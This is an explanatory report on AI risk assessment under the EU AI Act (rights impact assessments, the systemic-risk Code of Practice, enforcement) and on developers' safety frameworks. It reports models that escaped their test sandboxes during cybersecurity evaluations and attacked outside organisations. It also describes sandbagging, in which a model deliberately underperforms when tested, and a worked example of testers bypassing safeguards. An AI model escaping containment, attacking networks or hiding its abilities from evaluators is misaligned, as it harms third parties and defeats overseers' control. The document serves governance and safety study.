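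National human rights institutions had asked for much of this. In April 2025 their European network, ENNHRI (2025), called for public consultation on the template and guidance to go with it. It also wanted assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights, which Article 27 does not require, or to get help from someone with that expertise.

### From a right to a rating

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, but Article 27 does not explain how to judge either. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights offer a method in *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written mainly for public authorities.

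The guide divides the work into five phases. In the first, the deployer decides which system and context to examine, who will do the work and whom to consult. In the second, it imagines specific scenarios in which the system could harm someone's rights, judges how severe and how likely each one is, and chooses measures to reduce the risk. ECNL's *Fundamental rights impact assessments* describes the later phases, which cover the decision on deployment, a public report, and monitoring once the system is running. Several of these steps go beyond Article 27, notably the public report and the formal decision on whether to deploy. ECNL and the Danish Institute insist that the assessment must inform that decision and not merely justify it afterwards.

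Suppose a bank wants to use a credit-scoring system for personal loans. It expects 20,000 applications a year, including 2,000 from people who have recently moved to the country and have short credit histories. Most of these newcomers belong to ethnic minorities, so the right to non-discrimination is at stake. In tests, the system refuses 15 per cent of the newcomers who would have repaid a loan, compared with 5 per cent of the other applicants who would have repaid. If 1,200 of the newcomers would repay, the bank would wrongly refuse 180 of them each year, 120 more than at the 5 per cent rate. These figures would be estimates, because a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

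Human rights practice follows the UN's Guiding Principles in judging severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it would be to put right. Being refused a loan for a holiday is a minor harm, but someone who can't get a loan for a car may lose a job. The refusal would be easy to remedy if another lender approved the loan, and much harder if most lenders used the same scoring product. The bank might reasonably rate the severity as high.

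Likelihood can be assessed for one person or for a whole group. A creditworthy newcomer has a 15 per cent chance of being wrongly refused, which an assessor might call low. But the system will almost certainly wrongly refuse some newcomers every year, and at a higher rate than everyone else. Discrimination is a pattern across a group, so the likelihood for the group is the better guide here.

The bank could then have a loan officer check rent payments and bank statements whenever an applicant is refused because of a short credit history. That should reduce wrongful refusals, but it would also expose more of the applicants' private lives to the bank. The assessor would have to rate non-discrimination again and then reassess privacy.

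*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a May 2026 method note by Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, addresses what to do with several such ratings. He wrote it for EU-funded researchers, and it is not official EU guidance. According to Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026), the method uses four levels of likelihood and four of severity for each right, with no numerical scores and no averaging between rights. So in the bank's case, strong data security could not offset discrimination against newcomers. Canada's method produces a single total, which allows low scores in one area to offset high ones in another.

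The drawback of keeping the rights separate is that somebody must still decide whether the system as a whole is acceptable. No threshold determines that decision, so two assessors could agree on every rating and still reach different conclusions.

Deployers already have other tools. In October 2026 Catalonia's data protection authority released free software that rates four risk indicators for each affected right, described in Rijo's *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (2026). *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, by Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, sets out a method that combines a questionnaire with a matrix of severity and probability for each right in the EU's Charter. Staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo worked on the method with academics.

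### Dutch practice and HUDERIA

Even if the rating is accurate, treating the newcomers this way may be unlawful. A court would ask whether the unequal effect serves a legitimate aim and whether the bank could achieve that aim with less harm. Dutch public bodies had a procedure for asking such questions before the AI Act existed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022) requires officials to discuss first why their organisation wants an algorithm at all. They then discuss the data and the algorithm, followed by how staff will use the output. Finally, they assess which rights the algorithm infringes, how seriously, and what could justify the infringement.

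Article 27 includes neither the opening question nor the closing one. The ECNL guide did draw directly on some of the Dutch experience, since Iris Muis of the Utrecht Data School, who helped write the Dutch assessment, also advised on the guide.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its HUDERIA method in November 2024. HUDERIA is voluntary and covers effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. Assessors using it consider the scale of a harm, the number of people it reaches, its probability and whether it can be reversed, and they engage with affected people as a distinct part of the process. The final method was adopted after the AI Act became law, so it could not have shaped Article 27, but it gives deployers a fuller procedure than the Act does.

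### What the Fundamental Rights Agency found

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed people who develop, sell and use AI in education, employment, migration, law enforcement and public benefits. Its report, *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that many of them did not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. According to the summary in Riehle's *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), many organisations had methods for data protection and discrimination but little for other rights. They paid limited attention to the presumption of innocence, fair trials and access to a remedy, all of which are central when police use software to assess suspects.

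Organisations also relied heavily on human oversight, the only safeguard Article 27 names for preventing harm. Oversight may fail if staff trust the system too much or cannot spot its errors. FRA concluded that self-assessment is often insufficient because organisations lack knowledge and may do only the minimum.

The interviews took place before anyone had to follow Article 27, so they describe the starting point and cannot show how well the duty will work. Interviews are also better for identifying kinds of gaps than for measuring how common each one is. Still, these interviews make it doubtful that a form based on the six points will produce good assessments without training or outside help.

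FRA also warned about a loophole in this duty. A provider can classify a system in one of the listed areas as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, and the deployer then does not have to carry out an assessment under Article 27. FRA wants regulators to apply this exception narrowly and monitor how providers use it, because a broad reading could exempt police systems that seriously affect people's rights.

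### Can a public body go further?

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an article in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so a city council may also consult residents, publish its whole assessment, or reject a system that complies fully with the Act. The article reads the Act as fully harmonising the duties of providers, so that a system approved for sale in one member state can be sold in all of them, but leaving public authorities free to scrutinise their own use more closely. On this reading, a provider that lost a sale could not challenge the decision under EU law. The article compares such decisions to rules on how shops sell goods, which EU courts have largely left to member states.

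The Act's first recital counts against reading Article 27 as a minimum. It describes the Act as preventing member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI unless the Act explicitly authorises the restriction, and Article 27 does not explicitly permit them to require more. The minimum reading is most convincing when a council decides what to buy for itself, because declining a product does not stop anyone else from using it. It is weaker for a national law that imposed a longer assessment on private banks, which would look much more like a restriction on the market. Courts have not had to settle the question because the duty does not yet apply.

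### How much can a deployer know?

A welfare office that buys an AI system did not train it and may have no staff who can test it. If the system is built on a general-purpose model, even the seller may not know why it makes certain mistakes. The office could then fill in all six parts of the assessment and still miss the main danger. FRA's finding about gaps in knowledge supports this objection.

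Under the Act, deployers assess a system with information from its provider. Providers must supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups, and point (d) requires deployers to take this information into account. Providers in turn must have written agreements with the companies that supply their AI models, covering the information and technical access the providers need to meet their own obligations. The deployer adds what the provider cannot know, such as whether a welfare office's records are out of date, which claimants struggle with online forms and whether caseworkers have time to question a recommendation.

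This answers the objection only where useful information reaches the deployer. A welfare office may learn little about a system's accuracy for disabled claimants in its own city from figures for the system's intended users in general, and a provider has a commercial reason to present its product favourably. The office could test the system on its own past cases before signing the contract, though Article 27 does not require this. Reisman and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a buyer has the most leverage at that stage.

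## How is systemic risk assessed under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to make their own assessment, covering dangers to society rather than the effects of one use. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, more than two years before any deployer has to comply with Article 27. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

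### What makes a risk systemic

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a risk to be systemic. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its effects must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's provider through the companies that build products on it to the people who use those products.

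High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a more capable model. A few years ago, only frontier models could write a convincing phishing email in any European language. Much smaller models can now do this, so the risk is hardly specific to frontier models any more, although victims still lose just as much money.

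The definition also leaves out most of the harms that older impact assessments were designed to catch. If a welfare office uses software built on a frontier model and wrongly cuts off a claimant's benefits, the harm is serious but falls outside the definition, because a much simpler program could have made the same mistake.

### The compute threshold

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

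Developers can estimate the total before training begins. For the kind of model behind most chatbots, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, while using 17 trillion tokens would slightly exceed it.

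A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Training compute is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. In a July 2025 statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety rules said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow them. The threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but estimates suggested that hundreds would cross it within a few years, many of them far behind the frontier. The experts wanted the Commission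 to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties:

- to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model;
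- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, without undue delay;
- to protect the model and the buildings and equipment that house it against attack and theft.

The article does not explain how to assess a risk or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice supplies a procedure in its Safety and Security chapter. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

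### Writing the framework

A signatory first writes a framework, covering all its models, that describes how it will assess risks, which levels of risk it recognises, and what safeguards it would need at each level. It must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the signatory has to explain its assumptions.

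The framework must be final at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and the signatory must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of its approval. At least once a year, the signatory must review the framework, including whether the procedures are still adequate and whether it has followed them. The review must cover any occasions when it did not, and why.

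The signatory also has to name the people responsible. It can, for example, give a senior executive the job of monitoring risk, provided that person does not also run research or product development. Similarly, a bank's chief risk officer does not also run the trading desk.

Between full assessments, the signatory runs lighter tests at points it has set in advance, such as when training compute reaches certain amounts. A poor result can trigger a full assessment. Whatever the results, the signatory must complete a full assessment before it puts the model on the market.

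### Finding and analysing the risks

Every full assessment covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The signatory must also look for other systemic risks from its model. For each risk, it then writes one or more scenarios describing how the harm could occur. The Code lets the signatory decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

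The analysis starts with information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, expert interviews, forecasts and studies of what competing models can do. This helps the company decide what to test. For instance, records of how criminals have broken into companies can help identify which of the criminals' tasks a model might take over.

The company then evaluates the model, for example with exam questions, simulated tasks, or an uplift study, which compares people with and without the model's help. Some of the testing must be open-ended so that testers can find abilities nobody anticipated. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

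A model may do poorly on a test only because the testers did not try hard enough to draw out its abilities. The signatory must therefore draw them out at least as well as the relevant attackers could, by giving the model tools, more computing time or extra training. It must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since a model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it. In most cases, independent outside evaluators must also test the model.

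Risk modelling connects these results to the scenario. The company traces the steps from the model's ability to the final harm and identifies what else would have to happen at each step. It then estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a range of financial losses, but the Code also allows a rating like "moderate" or "critical".

After release, the company keeps gathering evidence from user feedback, misuse reports, outside researchers and public forums where people exchange malicious software. The new evidence can change the assessment, because millions of users will try things that a few dozen testers did not.

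### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The signatory compares its findings with the systemic risk tiers in its framework. A tier is a level of risk defined at least partly by what the model can do. Each tier must be measurable, and each risk needs at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Without this last rule, a signatory could leave out of its framework any level of risk above that of its current model. For risks outside the four compulsory ones, the signatory can use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk.

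The company must also apply a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests missed something, or the safeguards fail. The Code sets neither the size of the margin nor the tiers.

If each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, the company may proceed. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the identification, analysis and acceptance steps. Unlike NEPA, the Code can therefore rule out a harmful option. But each signatory writes its own definition of acceptable risk, applies it to its own product, and earns money if it finds the risk acceptable.

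Safeguards can include filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask, or releasing the model to a few vetted customers first. They must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The company must also protect the model from theft, including theft by a team roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This security duty does not apply if the model is less capable than one anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

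### The Model Report

In a Model Report for the AI Office, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins, and say under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold. It must also report its evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which let officials see some of what the model did as well as its score. The report also includes a general description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

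The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version with the main justification. The company does not have to wait for the office's approval in either case.

A company may have to update its assessment of a model after a serious incident, a near miss, a new use or a material change in the model's abilities. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, unless a model's capabilities and behaviour are unchanged or a more capable replacement is less than a month away.

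There is also an exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, which might cover a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. A company can claim the exemption for a given risk if it foresees no materially different scenario, the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks (apart from immaterial differences), and the company knows of nothing else that makes the new model more dangerous. The company then needs no outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company also does not have to provide the six-monthly updates.

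The exemption avoids repeating weeks of tests on a model that can do less than its predecessor, but it has two weaknesses. The older model used for comparison may never have had a full assessment, because a company can use any model that was on the market before the chapter's publication if it knows the model well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think the risks unacceptable. Small increases in ability could also add up over several generations if each new model is compared only with the last. If the comparison model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

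### An example: cyber offence

A company about to release a model that is very good at programming might assess a cyber-offence scenario in which a criminal group of ordinary skill uses the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software, break into several hospitals and lock their records for ransom. Choosing this scenario already involves judgement, since a hostile state attacking a power grid would call for different tests.

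The company estimates from incident records and interviews with security experts that 20 groups would try this within a year. This estimate is rough because the records miss undetected groups. The company also checks which other models the criminals could use, since a model adds little danger if they can download an equally good one.

The company then builds 40 simulated networks. In its normal form, the model takes over 14 of them. After engineers remove its refusal training and give it better tools, it takes over 22, or 55 per cent. With so few networks, the modified model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 70 per cent.

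In a second evaluation, testers try to bypass the safeguards in the version meant for release. They get useful help with an attack in 24 of 200 attempts (12 per cent). A group that made 50 independent attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once, so the company assumes that all 20 groups would get help.

The simulations cannot show how often such help would lead to a successful attack on real hospitals, because real hospitals have staff who may notice an intruder. The experts' guesses range from 5 to 30 per cent, which implies between one and six successful campaigns a year.

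In the company's framework, a model reaches the second of three tiers if it can take control of 60 per cent of the simulated networks. The company applies a safety margin of ten points and treats the tier as reached at 50 per cent, so this model, which scored 55 per cent, is in the second tier. The company may release a second-tier model only if testers get past the safeguards in no more than 5 per cent of attempts. Testers got past this model's safeguards in 12 per cent of attempts, so it does not meet the condition for release.

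The company adds a filter for attack code and closes any account after five suspicious requests. It tests the safeguards again, and the testers succeed in 30 of 1,000 attempts, or 3 per cent. A group limited to five attempts now has about a 14 per cent chance of getting help, so about three of the 20 groups would get it. The estimate falls to between 0.14 and 0.84 campaigns a year, or from about one every seven years to nearly one a year.

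That estimate assumes that the groups do not open new accounts. If new accounts let each group make 50 attempts, its chance of getting help would rise to 78 per cent, and the estimate would rise to between 0.8 and 4.7 campaigns a year. The company would need evidence about how well its identity checks work, and would have to decide how much its safety margin should allow for groups evading them.

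If the company trusts its checks, it has met its own criterion and may release the model. Someone else might look at the same figures and find nearly one attack on hospitals a year unacceptable. The company chose the 60 per cent tier, the ten-point margin and the 5 per cent limit, and must defend those choices in the Model Report. It must also list the conditions that would undermine its case, such as criminals finding a way to open accounts in bulk.

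### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

The highest estimate in the example is more than thirty times the lowest, even though ransomware has plenty of past cases. Nobody has comparable records for a pandemic started with a model's help, or for a model that permanently escapes human control. The main criticism of the method is that a probability for such an event can look like a measurement when it is mostly the opinion of the people who produced it.

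In probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear engineering, analysts break a rare accident down into a chain of more ordinary failures, estimate the chance of each, and combine the results. A US study published in 1975 used this method to estimate the chance of a reactor core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review for the nuclear regulator concluded in 1978 that the study had understated its uncertainty. The following year, a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a stuck valve and mistakes by the operators. The study's account of how an accident might happen held up better than its overall estimate, since it had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers when regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks.

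The method is harder to apply to AI because criminals look for ways around a safety system, which a mechanical part such as a valve doesn't do. The steps also may not be independent, since a group skilled enough to defeat a model's safeguards is probably better than average at attacking hospitals too.

The other answer is to act on a test result without first estimating the probability of harm. For example, a model that takes over a certain share of test networks must have stronger protections. The Code's tiers allow this because a company can define them by capability alone. Outsiders can check whether a model crossed a threshold more easily than they can check a forecast. But somebody still has to set the threshold, and choosing 60 per cent over 40 depends on a view about how much harm each score would lead to. This approach also fails if the model scores below its true ability in the test.

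The Code combines the two. Signatories must estimate probability and severity, but they can do so in words, and they make the final decision using tiers and a safety margin. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data. This compromise is reasonable, though it lets a company describe a risk as "moderate" even when it could produce a careful numerical estimate.

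Even a poor estimate can help compare two versions of the same model. In the example, the new safeguards cut the expected number of attacks by a factor of seven, provided the account closures hold. The reduction is the same whether 5 or 30 per cent of the helped groups would succeed, because that share does not change between versions. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the safeguards help, but much less confident that the remaining risk is small enough.

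### Who signed the Code

Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code. The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. It has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying, and the Commission has said that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information. Meta can therefore argue for a different procedure, but it can't rely on the ready-made one in the Code.

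### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The percentage sets the maximum for the largest developers, because 3 per cent of their turnover is more than €15 million.

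The AI Office has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 people in the office's safety unit, along with higher pay and faster hiring.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how companies would stop humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators had, and how companies monitored models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques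 de sécurité* adds that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the company for not answering.

By then the Commission had two incidents to consider. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, but a realistic test of cyber offence involves letting a model attack something, so it can cause the harm it is meant to measure. The Code partly addresses this risk by requiring sandboxes, which isolate a model from the outside world.

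The incidents also tested the reporting duty. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to both the AI Office and the public. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but this deadline helps only if they agree that the breach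 was serious. Herbosch argues that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

That month, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) described this threat as new in connection with specific incidents. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has since asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

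It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the doubt in October, and lawyers have pointed to an exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. But Article 55 explicitly includes risks from developing a model, and a breach of someone else's network extends beyond the laboratory. The answer may depend on which models escaped, because a company could more easily claim the exemption for an unreleased model than for a version of one already on sale in the EU.

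In November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories of an open letter to EU leaders pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and evaluation results. Even a close reading of a Model Report cannot show by itself that the company ran its tests well.

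On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

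## How do AI developers' own safety frameworks assess risk?

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to define levels of risk but lets each company choose its own. The leading developers had already begun defining such levels. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind issued its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These safety frameworks began as voluntary promises about what each company would do if its models became dangerous. The companies have since rewritten them several times, and some US states now require developers to have a safety framework.

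### From a severe harm to a threshold

To write a safety framework, a company starts with a severe harm, such as a deliberately caused epidemic, and asks what has prevented it so far. Few of the people who might want a biological weapon know how to make one, so a model that could guide them would remove an important obstacle. The company makes that ability a capability threshold, tests its models for it during development, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches the threshold.

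The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For models that cross this threshold, Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests, and pays outsiders to report ways around them. It also guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could run the model without the classifiers.

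Tests rarely settle whether a model has reached a threshold like this. No company can ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so testers use substitutes such as exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks. A cautious company therefore adds the safeguards once it can no longer rule out that the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had established that the model needed them.

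By September 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its newest model was past the first threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's pre-release tests, places it "with some uncertainty" below the second threshold, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with strict filters on biology and cybersecurity, and to vetted people and organisations as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser filters.

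Other developers have adopted the same basic approach, though not all of its parts. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' policies. All twelve covered accountability and how the company would update the policy, but only eight gave conditions for halting development, and only seven addressed how testers should draw out a model's full abilities.

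### Which dangers have a threshold

Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cover different dangers. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | High and Critical | Critical levels |
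| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High and Critical | Critical levels |
| AI that speeds up AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Critical levels |
| Misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developer did not intend | One threshold | Under study, no threshold | Grouped with AI research |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Dropped in April 2025 | Added in September 2025 |

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and the Critical threshold if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

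These lists depend heavily on each company's judgement, as their treatment of manipulation shows. OpenAI rated models on persuasion under its first framework, but it removed the category in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would handle the danger through its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by watching for violations after release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained the overall revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework.

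In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* with risk tiers for the four risks that every signatory of the EU's Code must assess, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document explains how its practices fit emerging legal requirements.

Anthropic's policy sets no threshold at which a model's hacking skill triggers stronger safeguards, although the company tests for that skill and restricts its public models accordingly. The September system card reports that the 5.1 model had the strongest cyber abilities of any model Anthropic had released, and that the company therefore chose a wider safety margin for its filters. Without a threshold, outsiders cannot use the policy to judge whether that margin was wide enough.

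### Who decides, and how often

Anthropic staff write a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Staff must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

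Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has already publicly analysed.

Developers support their conclusions mostly with qualitative arguments. On misalignment, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can keep hidden. It rates some of the supporting claims as only "somewhat likely". The report also includes a review in which Claude, the model under assessment, evaluates the argument. The September system card rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" rather than "very low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain. Nobody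 outside the company can tell how far apart the two ratings are in probability.

OpenAI ties its assessments to model releases rather than a fixed schedule. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each new frontier model and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides, and a board committee oversees the process. In its first framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further tuning, but in version 3.0 it promised only regular evaluation. Version 3.1 (April 2026) added a section on governance. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this section thin and finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

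A fixed schedule also has drawbacks. Anthropic (2026) lists lapses from the first year in its public log of the policy's history. One set of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic then extended the interval from three months to six because, it said, the shorter deadline had pushed teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones.

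### What would stop a release

Anthropic's policy used to contain the clearest promise to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under the earlier policy, the company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

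In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew that unconditional promise. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and has moved many of the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while competitors carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

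The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. In a close race against a careless rival, when the commercial pressure to continue would be greatest, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

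OpenAI will release a model that reaches the High threshold only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It also requires safeguards during development for models that reach the Critical threshold. Fortune described the 2025 revision as a loosening, because OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". This comparison is partly misleading, because the old rating measured the risk left after safeguards, while the new threshold measures the model's ability before them.

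A second change in 2025 loosened the framework by allowing OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risk has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than that developer. Even so, if several companies adopt this rule, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearly better than the old one, but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

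Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. In September 2025 it extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research, since a model can affect that research without being released. Google DeepMind (2025) also said it had sharpened the definitions of its critical levels to identify the threats that most need strict control. In April 2026 it supplemented these levels with "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

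### One threshold in 2026

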